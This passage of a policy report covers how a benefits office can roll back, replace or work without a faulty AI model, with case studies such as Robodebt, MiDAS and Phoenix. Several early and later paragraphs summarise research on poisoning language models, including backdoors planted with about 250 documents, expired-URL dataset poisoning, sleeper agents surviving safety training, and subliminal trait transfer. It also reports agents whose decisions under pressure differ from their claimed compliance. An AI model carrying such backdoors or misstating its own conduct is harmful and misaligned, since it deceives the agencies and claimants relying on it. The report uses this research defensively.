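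In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The backdoor was simple, making a model produce gibberish after a certain phrase, and today's leading models are far larger than those tested. Even so, the result suggests that investigators may have to find a few hundred documents among billions.

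Knowing when a developer chose its sources may not help either, because a source that was harmless then could become malicious later. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied datasets that consist of lists of web addresses. An attacker can buy an expired address on such a list and change what appears there before a developer downloads it. For about $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets.

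The model's behaviour gives few clues to when a backdoor was inserted. If the first bad answer comes in October, that may only mean that someone first used the trigger then.

Several versions of a model can also share the same early training. OpenAI has said that it makes its ChatGPT updates by applying new post-training, the later stage that shapes how a model responds. If the poisoned documents were in the base model's training data, every version built on it could contain the backdoor. Further training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues planted backdoors in models and found that some survived standard safety training.

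If the office doesn't know when a model was tampered with, it can assign probabilities to the possible dates. Suppose it has releases from January, April and July, and finds evidence of tampering in the July release. Investigators think there is a 60% chance that the tampering happened after April, a 30% chance that it happened between January and April, and a 10% chance that it happened earlier. The April release then has a 40% chance of being compromised, and the January release a 10% chance. Both exceed the 7.5% threshold from the earlier example, so the office shouldn't run either release. It needs a model from another developer, or staff to do the work, until the investigators can narrow down the date.

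The office can record the hash of each downloaded weight file on arrival and store it on a separate system. If the hash still matches, nobody has altered the file since. The check can't detect tampering that happened before the download.

### Decisions that rollback doesn't reverse

Restoring a sound model stops new errors, but earlier decisions stay in force until somebody changes them. Two government fraud and debt systems show how long that can take. Neither used a general-purpose AI model, but both made decisions faster than staff could check them.

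Michigan's MiDAS, the unemployment fraud system introduced in October 2013, compared claimants' records with information from employers. In some cases it spread a person's earnings evenly over a quarter, so someone who had stopped work halfway through appeared to have earned wages while claiming benefits. It sent questionnaires to online accounts that many people no longer checked, and treated a missing reply as grounds for finding fraud. The penalty was four times the alleged overpayment, plus interest.

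The state later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that the system had made without human involvement and found that 93% were wrong. Claimants and their supporters filed a federal lawsuit in April 2015, and the agency stopped fully automatic fraud findings that August, 22 months after the launch. Repaying and compensating claimants took far longer. By 2017 the state had refunded about $21 million. Other claimants had to go to the Michigan Supreme Court to establish their right to seek damages, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement in October 2022, seven years after the automatic findings stopped.

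Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, divided a person's annual income from tax records by 26 and treated the result as their income in every fortnight. A student who earned A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then claimed benefits while earning nothing, would be treated as earning A$500 every fortnight, including those on benefits, and so would appear to owe money. People who disputed a debt had to find payslips that could be years old.

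Government lawyers warned in late 2014, before the scheme started, that averaging might not be lawful. A tribunal member rejected debts based on it in March 2017, but the government did not stop relying on averaging alone until November 2019. The legal error affected every debt that rested only on averaging, even if the amount was right.

The Federal Court judge who approved a settlement in 2021 found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government agreed to cancel the debts, refund the money and pay another A$112 million. In September 2025, almost six years after the averaging stopped, it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

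A technician could have turned off either system in an afternoon, but officials didn't act on warnings. Afterwards they had to identify the people affected, recalculate what each was owed and settle their legal claims. An agency can shorten this work if staff can use its records to find the affected cases without waiting for people to appeal.

### The records needed to reopen cases

After a fault, the benefits office has to answer four questions about each claim, and each requires its own record.

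| Question | Record for each decision |
|---|---|
| Did the faulty version handle this claim? | The model version, release number and time |
| Would a sound version have treated it differently? | The input, including the prompt and the passages that the search software found |
| What did the model recommend or do? | The output and any actions by the agent |
| Did the fault affect the claimant? | The human action: who reviewed the output, what they changed and what the office finally did |

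The record has to contain the input as the model received it, because the claimant may have updated their address or work history since then, and the search index may now contain different rules. The record also needs some detail about what the human did, because a clerk who approves 200 recommendations in an hour probably hasn't corrected many of them.

In the earlier example, the faulty model sorted 1,900 claims over 38 hours. If each review takes 20 minutes, checking them all takes about 630 hours. An office that hasn't recorded the model version may know only that the fault occurred sometime in the past month. It would then have to review 36,000 claims, which would take 12,000 hours.

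If the office saved the model's inputs, it can reduce the work further by running the 1,900 claims through a sound version and starting with those where the answer changes. If 250 answers change, clerks can review those claims in about 83 hours. Both versions may be wrong about some of the other 1,650, so clerks should also check a random sample of those. If they check 100 and find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 3%, which still allows for up to 50 wrong decisions.

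The records have to last as long as a fault might go unnoticed. The EU AI Act's six-month minimum for logs is too short for a case like MiDAS. An agency that deleted its logs after six months would have lost the first 16 months of records by the time the automatic findings stopped. The office should keep the records at least until the period for appeals and recovering debts has ended. Since they contain personal information, it should also restrict who can read them and record each use.

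While staff review the cases, the office should pause debt collection and restore any payments it stopped because of the model's output. It should write to the people affected and reopen their cases itself, since some won't know a model was involved and others will have given up. When most decisions are wrong, it is fairer to cancel them all and reinvestigate only where there is independent evidence. In Michigan's review, that would have meant setting aside fewer than 1,600 sound fraud findings to clear more than 20,000 people at once.

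Corrections also have to reach everyone who received the original decision. If the office has told a tax authority to withhold a refund, or passed a debt to a collection agency, changing its own record won't stop the withholding or the collection. The decision record should list where the office sent each result, so staff can send the correction to the same places and check that recipients acted on it.

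## Replacing one model with another

If every earlier version is unsafe or no longer available, the office needs a different model. Connecting one can take minutes, but checking whether the service still works properly takes much longer.

A substitute has interface compatibility if it accepts the same requests and returns answers that the office's software can read. It has behavioural compatibility if the service still gives the right results. A technician can check the interface with a few requests, but checking behaviour requires running the substitute on many past claims and having clerks examine the answers.

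Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, examined nearly 4,000 changes to public code that mentioned a retired model. Programs that only sent prompts needed a median of 6 new lines to change models. Agents needed 63, and programs with a document search needed 155. Programs built on a fine-tuned model needed 693, because the extra training doesn't carry over to a new model. Colorado, which trained its models on past claims, would have to repeat that training to replace them.

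Even a small change can go wrong. Some replacement models rejected a setting that the old one had accepted, such as the limit on answer length. In about 8% of the genuine replacements, the program hid the failure. One breed-identification tool, for example, answered "Golden Retriever" every time. A benefits office would have a similar problem if its software put every claim in the "ask for more information" queue whenever the model failed to respond.

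Few of these developers seem to have checked behaviour, since fewer than 5% of the change descriptions mentioned an evaluation or a set of tests. Kim estimates that 82% of the genuine replacements came after the vendor had shut down the old model, compared with 13% for one service where OpenAI gave a year's notice. An emergency withdrawal gives no notice, so the office has to test the replacement beforehand.

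### Negative flips

A new model with a better average score can still make errors that the old one didn't. Suppose the office tests both models on 1,000 past claims with known correct outcomes. The old model gets 920 right and the new one gets 930.

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 875 | 45 |
| Old model wrong | 55 | 25 |

The 45 claims that the old model handled correctly and the new one gets wrong are negative flips. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), an early paper on the problem in image recognition, defined the negative flip rate as their share of all cases:

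negative flip rate = 45 / 1,000 = 4.5%

Some later researchers divide by the number of cases the old model got right, which gives 45 / 920, or 4.9%. An agency comparing published rates should check which definition each rate uses.

At 1,200 claims a day, a rate of 4.5% means the new model would missort 54 claims a day that the old model would have sorted correctly. The new model makes fewer errors, but 45 of its 70 errors are new, and clerks who have learned where the old model goes wrong won't know to look for them. The office should also group these new errors by harm, because asking an honest claimant for an unnecessary document is much less serious than accusing them of fraud.

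Negative flips also occur when a developer updates its own model. *MUSCLE* (2024) found rates above 60% in some language model updates, and more flips when the new model was only slightly better. Some of its tests scored summaries on a continuous scale, where even small changes can register as flips. The researchers reduced the rate by training an added component to stay consistent with the old model. An agency that rents a model usually can't do this, so it has to find the flips by testing.

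For *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) put 900 questions on specialist knowledge, mathematics and following instructions to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, asking each model every question 50 times. They counted a question as worse only if the share of correct answers fell by at least 20 percentage points and chance was an unlikely explanation. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, average scores rose in all three subjects, but between 5% and 8.3% of the questions got reliably worse. The researchers chose tests that were neither too easy nor too hard for the models, so an office with simpler work might see fewer declines.

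The repetition matters because a model can answer the same question differently each time. When Xu and Wu picked one answer per question from each model, only 87 of the 202 reliable declines showed up as flips, and another 88 apparent flips weren't reliable declines. The office should run each test claim several times, especially those where a mistake would do the most harm.

Predicting which claims will flip would save the office work. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested several predictors on small open-weight models and found that none worked best everywhere. The new model's confidence was the best predictor on multiple-choice questions, while measures of how far the two versions differed often helped more with code and harder mathematics. Some flips also occurred on cases that hadn't been difficult for the old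 model, so testing only the hard claims would miss some.

### Moving prompts

Rewriting prompts can fix some of the failures that a replacement model introduces. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes a business search tool whose prompts passed every test on GPT-4-32k. With the same prompts, GPT-4.1 passed 98% of the tests and GPT-4.5-preview passed 97.3%. GPT-4.1 followed instructions more literally and no longer filled in steps that the prompts had left implicit. Once the developers spelled out those steps, it passed every test. The developers could see both models' failures while rewriting the prompts, so the result doesn't show how the new prompts would handle unfamiliar questions. They built a separate set of 110 questions for testing future changes.

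*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service system with 5.3 million chats a month that had less trouble replacing its model, Claude 3 Haiku, which was due to be retired. The team dropped two candidates that couldn't reliably produce the required output format, and fixed the same problem in a third, Qwen3-32B, by adding examples to its prompt. Qwen3-32B then answered correctly more often than the old model, by an estimated 6 to 10 percentage points. For another candidate, neither manual changes nor automatic tools produced a prompt that was clearly better than the original. The team compared the models by average correctness, so it could have missed negative flips, where the new model gets wrong what the old one got right.

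Experiments with many models suggest that the effect of moving a prompt from one model to another is hard to predict. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) moved prompts tuned for one model to others, in 49 pairings. Accuracy on chess puzzles rose in 31, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. The prompt that helped its own model most made five of the seven others worse. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), prompts tuned for one of 11 models lowered the others' accuracy by only 1.4% on average, but almost 10% of individual answers changed.

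The office should keep a tested prompt for each model it might use. It can start from the existing prompt, since rewriting doesn't always help.

### Moving agents

An agent is harder to move to another model because it also relies on a harness, the software that gives the model its tools, reports errors and determines when to stop. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 66 combinations of models and harnesses. On one set of command-line tasks, Claude Opus 5 completed 57% in the OpenHands harness and 30% in the PI harness, while GPT-6 Astra completed 49% in OpenHands and 60% in PI. An office that chose its substitute from a ranking made with a different harness could easily pick the model that performs worse in its own.

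Some of the failures occurred because OpenHands ends a run when a model repeats the same failing action. This stopped 48 runs by the model Kimi K3, which kept sending an edit command without the text to insert. On one task, Kimi had finished its design before OpenHands stopped it, and the same design passed in two other harnesses.

Training can also tie a model to its harness. Models in *Orchard* (2026) solved 53.5% to 57.9% of software tasks in the harness they had trained with, but only 19% to 28% in another. But *MemoHarness* (2026) used a harness developed with one model on six others, and all six improved. A harness can therefore suit several models, but the office has to test the combination it will use.

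An office learns very little by asking a new model whether it will follow the rules. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave three open-weight models the same role description, principles and memories of resisting pressure. They first asked each model how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, then put it in such a situation and pushed back on its decision. Over 5,760 runs in 12 regulated fields, all three models said they would comply, but their decisions under pressure differed significantly between some pairs. The shared instructions and memories greatly improved compliance in one model and made little difference in the other two.

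The old agent's history can also affect its successor. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) switched models partway through linked tasks such as planning a trip. When a stronger model took over from a weaker one with the full history, it picked up some of the weaker model's habits, such as checking its work less often. It completed 23.7% of the remaining tasks, compared with 29.9% when it received summaries. When a weaker model took over from a stronger one, it completed 28.6% with the full history and 14.7% with summaries.

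These were ordinary working habits, not harmful behaviour, but an office that has withdrawn an unsafe model has good reason to be cautious. It should give the new agent the software's list of open claims and the facts of each, and withhold the old model's reasoning and summaries, which could contain the same fault.

### Four ways to keep a substitute ready

A cold standby is a model that the office has chosen and approved but not connected. A warm standby is connected and regularly tested, but handles no real claims. A live standby continuously handles a small share of real claims. In parallel running, both models process every claim, but the office acts on only one model's answers.

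Suppose either model costs $0.50 a claim, or $600 a day for all 1,200. The table gives plausible figures for this office.

| Arrangement | What the substitute does beforehand | Time to switch | Extra model fees per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold standby | Nothing | 3 days | None |
| Warm standby | Sorts 200 past claims a week as a test | 1 hour | $100 |
| Live standby | Sorts 10% of real claims | 5 minutes | None, as only one model sorts each claim |
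| Parallel running | Sorts every claim, without affecting the outcome | 5 minutes | $4,200 |

In the earlier example, working without any model costs the office $150,000 a day. Connecting and testing a cold standby for three days would cost $450,000, while switching to a warm standby in an hour would cost about $6,000. Options faster than a warm standby would save only a few thousand dollars more per withdrawal.

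A live standby also shows how well the substitute handles current claims, though some claimants will get worse decisions if it is the weaker model. Parallel running can reveal a fault in either model, because the two will suddenly start to disagree more often. But clerks have to look into the disagreements. In the test above, one model was right and the other wrong on 100 of 1,000 claims. At that rate, they would disagree on at least 120 claims a day. Checking 120 claims at 20 minutes each would take 40 hours of staff time a day, so the office would probably check only a sample.

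Parallel running needs particular care with agents. If both agents had permission to act, an employer would receive every letter twice. The second agent should only record what it would have done.

A warm standby is enough for most benefits offices. A service that can't stop for an hour, such as ambulance dispatch, needs a live standby or parallel running. In either case, the agency should reserve enough capacity for its full workload, because many organisations may try to move to the same substitute on the same day if a widely used model becomes unsafe.

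### When the substitute has the same fault

Changing models achieves little if the new one makes the same mistakes. Suppose each of two models is faulty 5% of the time. If their faults are independent, both are faulty

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time.

If the second model is faulty in 40% of the cases where the first one is, the figure becomes

0.05 × 0.40 = 2%.

If the substitute fails on 40% of the claims the first model gets wrong, the two models share eight times as many failures as the substitute's general error rate of 5% would suggest. On 1,200 claims a day, that means 24 shared failures instead of 3. For an office that has already found a fault in its first model, the 40% is the relevant rate.

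The office can estimate this overlap from its own tests. In the table of 1,000 claims, the new model was wrong on 25 of the 80 claims that the old one got wrong (31%), but on only 7% of claims overall. If the errors had been independent, the two models would have shared about 6.

Two studies found that language models often make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when their developers differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different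 developers, and also found that mistakes became more similar as ability increased.

These percentages describe how alike two wrong answers are. They can't replace the 40% in the calculation, which is how often the second model is wrong when the first is. But they do show that agreement between two models is weak evidence that either is right. For example, in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

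Testing models in pairs may also understate the risk that they all fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 67 leading models were all wrong on 5.2% of a set of mathematics questions, although the correlations between pairs predicted only 2.3%. The evidence on how ability affects shared failures is less consistent. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that AI-written programs tended to fail on the same inputs, but that stronger models' failures were more distinct from those of other models. An office shouldn't assume that two good models will fail together, or that they will fail separately, on the claims it handles.

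Faults can spread between models in at least three ways.

Developers often train on the same public web pages. If an attacker plants malicious documents there, models from competing companies could end up with the same backdoor.

Models from different developers may also run on the same cloud, so an outage or an intruder who controls the host could affect both.

A third route is training one model on another's output. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another's traits, including harmful ones, from data that seems unrelated to them. Filtering out every visible sign of those traits doesn't prevent it. The effect occurs when both models start from the same base weights, so it is most worrying for models such as two fine-tuned versions of one open-weight model.

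The right substitute depends on the suspected cause. If the fault may come from training, the office should choose another developer's model, built on different base weights. If someone may have broken into the host, the office needs a model on a different cloud. If the fault is in the office's own prompt or search index, changing the model won't help. When the cause is unknown, the office should run the claims that exposed the fault through the substitute before connecting it. If the substitute handles them correctly, it is less likely to share the fault, but the test can't rule out a hidden one.

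A slightly less accurate model may be worth keeping in reserve if its errors differ from those of the deployed model. Suppose one candidate gets 5% of all claims wrong, but 40% of the claims that the deployed model gets wrong. A second candidate gets 7% of all claims wrong, but only 10% of those the deployed model gets wrong. The second candidate is less accurate overall, but it is more likely to correctly decide the claims that caused the withdrawal.

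### Approving a substitute in advance

Even a tested substitute needs an authorization to operate before a federal agency can run it. Security staff have to examine the system, document its risks and get an official to sign the authorization. *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a policy brief on military software, describes this process as a major barrier and reports criticism that it is slow and duplicative.

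Cloud services have also had to wait for FedRAMP approval. New services expected this to take two to three years, and they needed an agency to sponsor them (FedRAMP, 2025). FedRAMP has since introduced a faster route. GSA (2025) announced that automated checks in a pilot had cut the process from months to a few weeks, and that AI services would get priority. FedRAMP's criteria limit this priority to conversational AI services for routine use by federal workers, with features such as central control of user accounts, so a specialised model for sorting claims might not qualify. After FedRAMP approves a service, the agency must still authorize its own use of it.

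Suppose approval takes 90 days, followed by 3 days to connect and test the model. An agency that starts this process after the withdrawal is without a model for 93 days, at a cost of almost $14 million in the benefits example. If the agency already has approval for a replacement, switching to a cold standby takes 3 days and switching to a warm one takes an hour. The security review involves the same work whether the agency does it before or after the withdrawal, but if it does the review before, the service is still running in the meantime.

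Advance approval should cover the whole deployment as it will run with the substitute model, including the agent's permissions and the data it will receive. For high-impact AI, the agency also needs to complete the testing and impact assessment that the White House budget office requires. Otherwise, it could have a secure substitute that it can't use for benefit decisions.

The approval also has to remain valid when the vendor updates the model. A vendor may retire the approved version with 60 days' notice, and an agency that approved only that version would have to repeat the approval process. It is better to approve the service together with a fixed set of tests that each new version must pass, and to reserve a fuller review for major changes.

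The quickest substitute to approve is often another model on a cloud service the agency already uses, because much of the security work is already done. But that substitute shares a host with the model it would replace, so a problem with the host could affect both. An agency could keep one substitute there for ordinary faults and, for its most important services, a second on a different host. When the State Department and the Pentagon had to replace Claude in 2026, the problem was with the vendor, so another company's model on the same cloud could have been suitable.

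The main objection to keeping a second model ready is that it doubles the testing. Each model needs its own prompts and security review, and every change to the service must be tested on both. A second vendor may also gain access to claimants' data. A small agency that struggles to test one model properly might do better to spend its time testing that model well.

The usual reply to concerns about extra testing is that only critical uses need a standby model. If an agency has 40 uses of AI and testing each takes 100 hours a year, standbys for all of them would add at most 4,000 hours. Standbys for six critical uses would add at most 600 hours, or 15% as much. Some of the work also carries over, because both models can be tested on the same past claims and correct answers.

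This reply is convincing as long as the agency decides which uses are critical by what would happen if they stopped. A tool that summarises meetings can be off for a month without much harm, however many people use it, but the model that sorts benefit claims can't be off that long unless clerks can take over its work.

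## Running the service without a model

If no other model is safe or ready, the benefits office has to do the work another way. It has five options:

- Staff decide each claim themselves, using the case record and the rules.
- Fixed rules, written in ordinary software, handle simple claims, for example by renewing a benefit when nothing on the form has changed.
- An older computer system takes over, if the office has kept one running.
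- A reduced service handles only some claims, or checks them less thoroughly.
- A pause stops a function until a model is available again.

The office can combine these options. For example, fixed rules might renew routine claims while staff decide the urgent ones and fraud reviews wait. Fixed rules still need testing because they can do as much harm as a model, as Robodebt and MiDAS did by applying simple formulas to thousands of people. Using a rule to pay someone provisionally is usually safer than using one to accuse them of something.

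### Which functions can lawfully pause

Many public services have legal deadlines. US states must normally decide an application for SNAP food assistance within 30 days, or within 7 days if the household has almost no income or savings. For Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, the limit is 45 days for most applications and 90 days for those based on disability. Medicaid's rules make an exception for emergencies beyond the agency's control, but an agency that switched off its own model and had no fallback might struggle to claim it.

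Existing payments have stronger protection. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer a hearing before it ends someone's welfare payments. An office therefore can't stop paying people just because it has nobody to review their cases.

An office can usually pause enforcement work, such as fraud reviews and debt collection, as long as it doesn't miss the time limits for bringing a case. It can also switch off conveniences, such as a chatbot or a tool that summarises meetings. The office should review its functions with a lawyer in advance and record the deadline for each, who may pause it, and how it will tell claimants.

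### How a backlog grows

Take a larger office that receives 2,000 claims a day. Its 50 staff close 2,200 a day with the model (44 each) but only 600 without it (12 each). After 10 days without the model, the number of unfinished claims is

(2,000 − 600) × 10 = 14,000.

When the model returns, the office closes only 200 more claims a day than it receives. Clearing the backlog therefore takes

14,000 / 200 = 70 days.

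The backlog takes seven times as long to clear as it took to build up, so claimants go on waiting after the outage ends on day 10. The backlog averages 7,000 claims in both periods, which means almost 90% of the extra waiting happens after the model is back.

The table compares some ways to reduce the delay. The fixed rules renew 700 routine claims a day, and the 25 borrowed staff work as fast as the permanent staff.

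| Arrangement | Closed per day without the model | Backlog after 10 days | Days to clear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff only, in order of arrival | 600 | 14,000 | 70 |
| Staff only, urgent claims first | 600 | 14,000, none urgent | 70 |
| Staff and fixed rules | 1,300 | 7,000 | 35 |
| 25 borrowed staff, who leave when the model returns | 900 | 11,000 | 55 |
| 25 borrowed staff, who stay until the backlog is gone | 900 | 11,000 | 9 |

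Triage, or sorting claims by urgency, changes who waits but doesn't shrink the backlog. If 300 of each day's claims come from people with no other income, staff can decide all of those and still have time for about 300 others. Staff need a way to recognise urgent claims without the model, such as a box on the application form.

Twenty-five borrowed staff can process an extra 300 claims a day without the model and 1,100 with it, so an office that can't get help during the outage should still ask for it when the model returns. The borrowed staff will need accounts and some training, and the model must have enough capacity for them.

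The office would need about 167 staff to keep up with 2,000 claims a day without a model, which few agencies could justify. Keeping a few more staff than the normal workload requires would cost less. With 55 staff instead of 50, the office would clear the backlog from a 10-day outage in 32 days. With 46, it could still handle all its claims in normal times, and a manager might see the other four posts as waste. But it would close only 24 more claims a day than it received, so clearing the backlog from the same outage would take about 600 days.

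### Canada's Phoenix pay system

Canada's government cut its payroll staff before it knew whether the new payroll software, Phoenix, worked. Phoenix was an ordinary system with no general-purpose AI, and it replaced a 40-year-old system that paid 290,000 federal employees. According to the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018), the government expected to save about C$70 million a year, mostly by replacing about 1,200 pay advisers in 46 departments with 460 at a new centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick. Pay advisers process changes such as promotions and parental leave, and correct mistakes.

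In the departments, each adviser had handled an average of 184 employees' pay files. The government expected each adviser at the new centre to handle 200, and 400 once Phoenix was running. By July 2015, before Phoenix launched, advisers at the centre could handle only about 150 each, or 69,000 in total. The centre already had 92,000 files, and managers transferred another 92,000 to it anyway.

Phoenix went live in February and April 2016 without some essential functions, such as processing retroactive pay. The Auditor General of Canada's *Phoenix Pay Problems* (2017) found that outstanding pay requests at the centre rose from about 95,600 just before the launch to 494,500 in June 2017. The centre closed more requests than it received in only two months of that period. Employees were entitled to most changes within about 30 days but waited more than three months on average. The department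 in charge took four months to recognise that it had a serious problem.

The government had passed up several chances to keep a fallback. Phoenix's managers cancelled a pilot in one department because the software had major defects and rescheduling would have delayed the launch. The consultancy Gartner recommended a gradual launch, with the old and new systems running in parallel, but the managers didn't consider its report before going ahead. They finished their contingency plan less than two weeks before the launch and never tested it. In all but one of the plan's scenarios, Phoenix would keep running while staff fixed the problems.

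By then the staff cuts were also hard to reverse. Goss Gilroy's *Lessons Learned from the Transformation of Pay Administration Initiative*, an independent study for the government, notes that the advisers' layoff notices took effect on 1 April 2016. Postponing them would have broken collective agreements unless top officials obtained an exception. Many experienced advisers had left or refused to move to Miramichi, and interviewees said a new adviser could take several years to learn the job. Judy Foote, the minister then responsible, recalled in testimony on openparliament.ca that officials told her there was "no going back", partly because the advisers had gone or taken other jobs.

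The audits don't prove that going back to the old system would have worked. That system was failing too, and requests were already piling up at the centre before Phoenix was introduced. In any case, keeping the old software would have achieved little without people who knew how to use it.

Several governments have tried to clear the backlog, but it remains. The Auditor General of Canada's *Opportunity to address risks before launching the government’s new pay system* counted 233,653 overdue transactions on 30 September 2025, of which 7% were more than six years old. CFJC Today's *Top public servants unanimously opposed ‘big bang’ pay switchover for public service* (2025) reported that a senior official put the cost of fixing the pay problems at more than C$5 billion.

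The government plans to run Phoenix alongside its replacement, Dayforce, and move departments over in stages. But in January 2026 it shortened the transition by about three years, partly to limit the cost and complexity of operating two pay systems. A benefits office faces the same choice on a smaller scale. It should keep its old system until the new service has worked through a full cycle, including its busiest month, and then decide openly whether to keep paying for the old one.

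### England's exam grades in 2020

Ofqual, England's exams regulator, could replace a failed statistical model within days because schools had already graded students by hand. After the government cancelled the 2020 summer exams during the pandemic, schools submitted the grade they thought each student would have achieved in each subject. Two teachers signed off each grade. The model then adjusted the grades to bring national results into line with earlier years. It did not adjust grades in very small classes because it had too little data on them.

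Students received their A-level results, which many need for university, on 13 August, and the government withdrew the algorithm's grades four days later. The UK government's *GCSE and A level students to receive centre assessment grades* said the process had produced too many inconsistent and unfair results. Students then received the higher of their teachers' grade and the algorithm's.

Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) reports that the algorithm had lowered 39.1% of 718,276 A-level grades and raised 2.2%. About 65% of students had at least one grade lowered and none raised. After the switch away from the algorithm, 97.8% of final grades matched the teachers' judgement.

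The teachers' grades were much more generous than exam results. In 2019, 25.2% of A-level grades were A or A*, the two highest. The figure was 27.6% under the algorithm (Whieldon, *A-level results 2020*, 2020) and 38.1% in the final results (Ofqual, *Grading GCSEs, AS and A levels in 2021*, 2020).

The increase was also uneven. The share of A and A* grades rose by 22.1 percentage points in music but 9.0 in mathematics, and by 17.1 points at independent schools but 9.7 at sixth-form colleges. The algorithm had also favoured independent schools, where the share rose by 5.4 points, compared with 0.2 at sixth-form colleges. About 8% of independent schools' entries came from very small classes, which kept their teachers' grades, compared with less than 1% at sixth-form colleges.

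Stratton, Zanin and Noden (2021), in *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020*, found that teachers' grades averaged about half a grade higher than grades in earlier years. As in those years, a student's earlier attainment was by far the best predictor of their grade, and they found no substantial new bias. Nobody can check the individual grades, because no student also took the exam.

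Ofqual knew before the switch that teachers' grades were generous. In its interim report, published on results day, it had warned that using them would make national results "implausibly high". The only correction it had prepared was the algorithm that the government then withdrew. An agency should decide in advance whether the known errors of its fallback are acceptable, and prepare a simpler correction if they aren't.

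The teachers had also made their judgements before the algorithm ran, so its faults couldn't have influenced them. A benefits office where clerks see the model's recommendation before deciding has no such independent record, so after a withdrawal the clerks would have to start each claim again.

### The Post Office's Horizon system

The UK Post Office shows what can happen when an organisation has no practical way to stop using a system. From 1999 it introduced Horizon in its branches, an accounting system built by a company that became part of Fujitsu. Horizon reported shortfalls that didn't exist. Courts convicted more than 900 people who ran branches, many of them based on its figures. In December 2019 the High Court ruled that bugs in Horizon had caused discrepancies in branch accounts.

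The Post Office couldn't simply switch Horizon off, because thousands of branches used it for every sale, pension payment and parcel. It tried to move to an IBM system in the mid-2010s but failed. A later in-house replacement ran late and over budget, and branches were still using Horizon in 2025, 25 years after its introduction.

The Post Office could have stopped treating Horizon's figures as proof of theft without waiting for a replacement. It could have kept the system as a till and required independent evidence before accusing anyone. An agency that can't remove a model because it depends on it too heavily can restrict its use in the same way. For example, a benefits office that doubts its model might keep using it to sort documents but stop using its fraud scores at once.

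### Why agencies give up automated systems

In *Automating Public Services* (2022), Redden, Brand and colleagues at the Data Justice Lab looked for government systems that agencies had paused or cancelled in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. They found 61 cases. Agencies had stopped 31 systems after putting them into use, nine after a pilot and three during development. The other 18 cases were bans or moratoriums, mostly on facial recognition, in places that may never have used the technology.

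Most cases had several causes. Officials' doubts about whether the system worked played a part in 31 of the 61 cases, criticism or protest by civil society groups in 26, media investigations in 24 and legal action in 19. Outside pressure was common even when the agency made the final decision. Of the 31 cancellations of systems already in use, 17 involved critical media coverage and 18 resulted from a government review or legal challenge.

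Johnson, Moharana and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied 40 campaigns against harmful public and private algorithms. Owners had abandoned 24 of the systems, mostly by choice. Decisions forced by a court or regulator took much longer, often several years. Lawyers for people receiving home care in Idaho spent 2,000 hours on their case.

Stand-alone products such as chatbots were easier to abandon than algorithms that other parts of a service relied on. In Arkansas, an algorithm cut the hours of home care that disabled people received. After a court ruled against it, officials rushed to set up a new way of allocating care, which meant training people to assess needs. Johnson and colleagues advise system owners to budget for a back-up plan and to minimize how much other parts of a service depend on the algorithm.

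Neither sample can show how often agencies withdraw systems or how often they keep bad ones. Redden and colleagues asked experts for examples and searched public documents, so they would have missed systems that agencies dropped quietly. More than half of their cases were in policing and justice. Johnson and colleagues chose well-documented campaigns and relied on the reasons that owners gave publicly.

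*To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) suggests that the reasons found for abandoning AI systems depend heavily on which cases are sampled. It identified 91 abandoned systems in a public database of AI incidents. Ethical concerns such as bias or privacy contributed to 81 of the decisions to abandon them, and a lack of money, time or expertise to only four. Practitioners surveyed for the same paper described 12 abandoned projects, and mostly blamed technical difficulties, limited resources and problems within their organisations. The survey was very small and covered many industries, and most of its projects had ended before launch, so the two sets of cases aren't directly comparable.

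The public record probably exaggerates the role of scandals in withdrawals. New York's MyCity chatbot had a scandal, but the city withdrew it to save money. An agency that prepares only for a dramatic failure may be unprepared for a budget cut, which also leaves it less money for a fallback when it needs one.

### Whether staff can still do the work

The capacity calculation assumed that staff could close 12 claims a day without the model. That may have been true before the office adopted it, but people can lose skills they no longer use, and new recruits may never learn them.

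The best-known recent evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool to highlight possible growths in the bowel during some examinations. In the three months before the tool arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without the tool.

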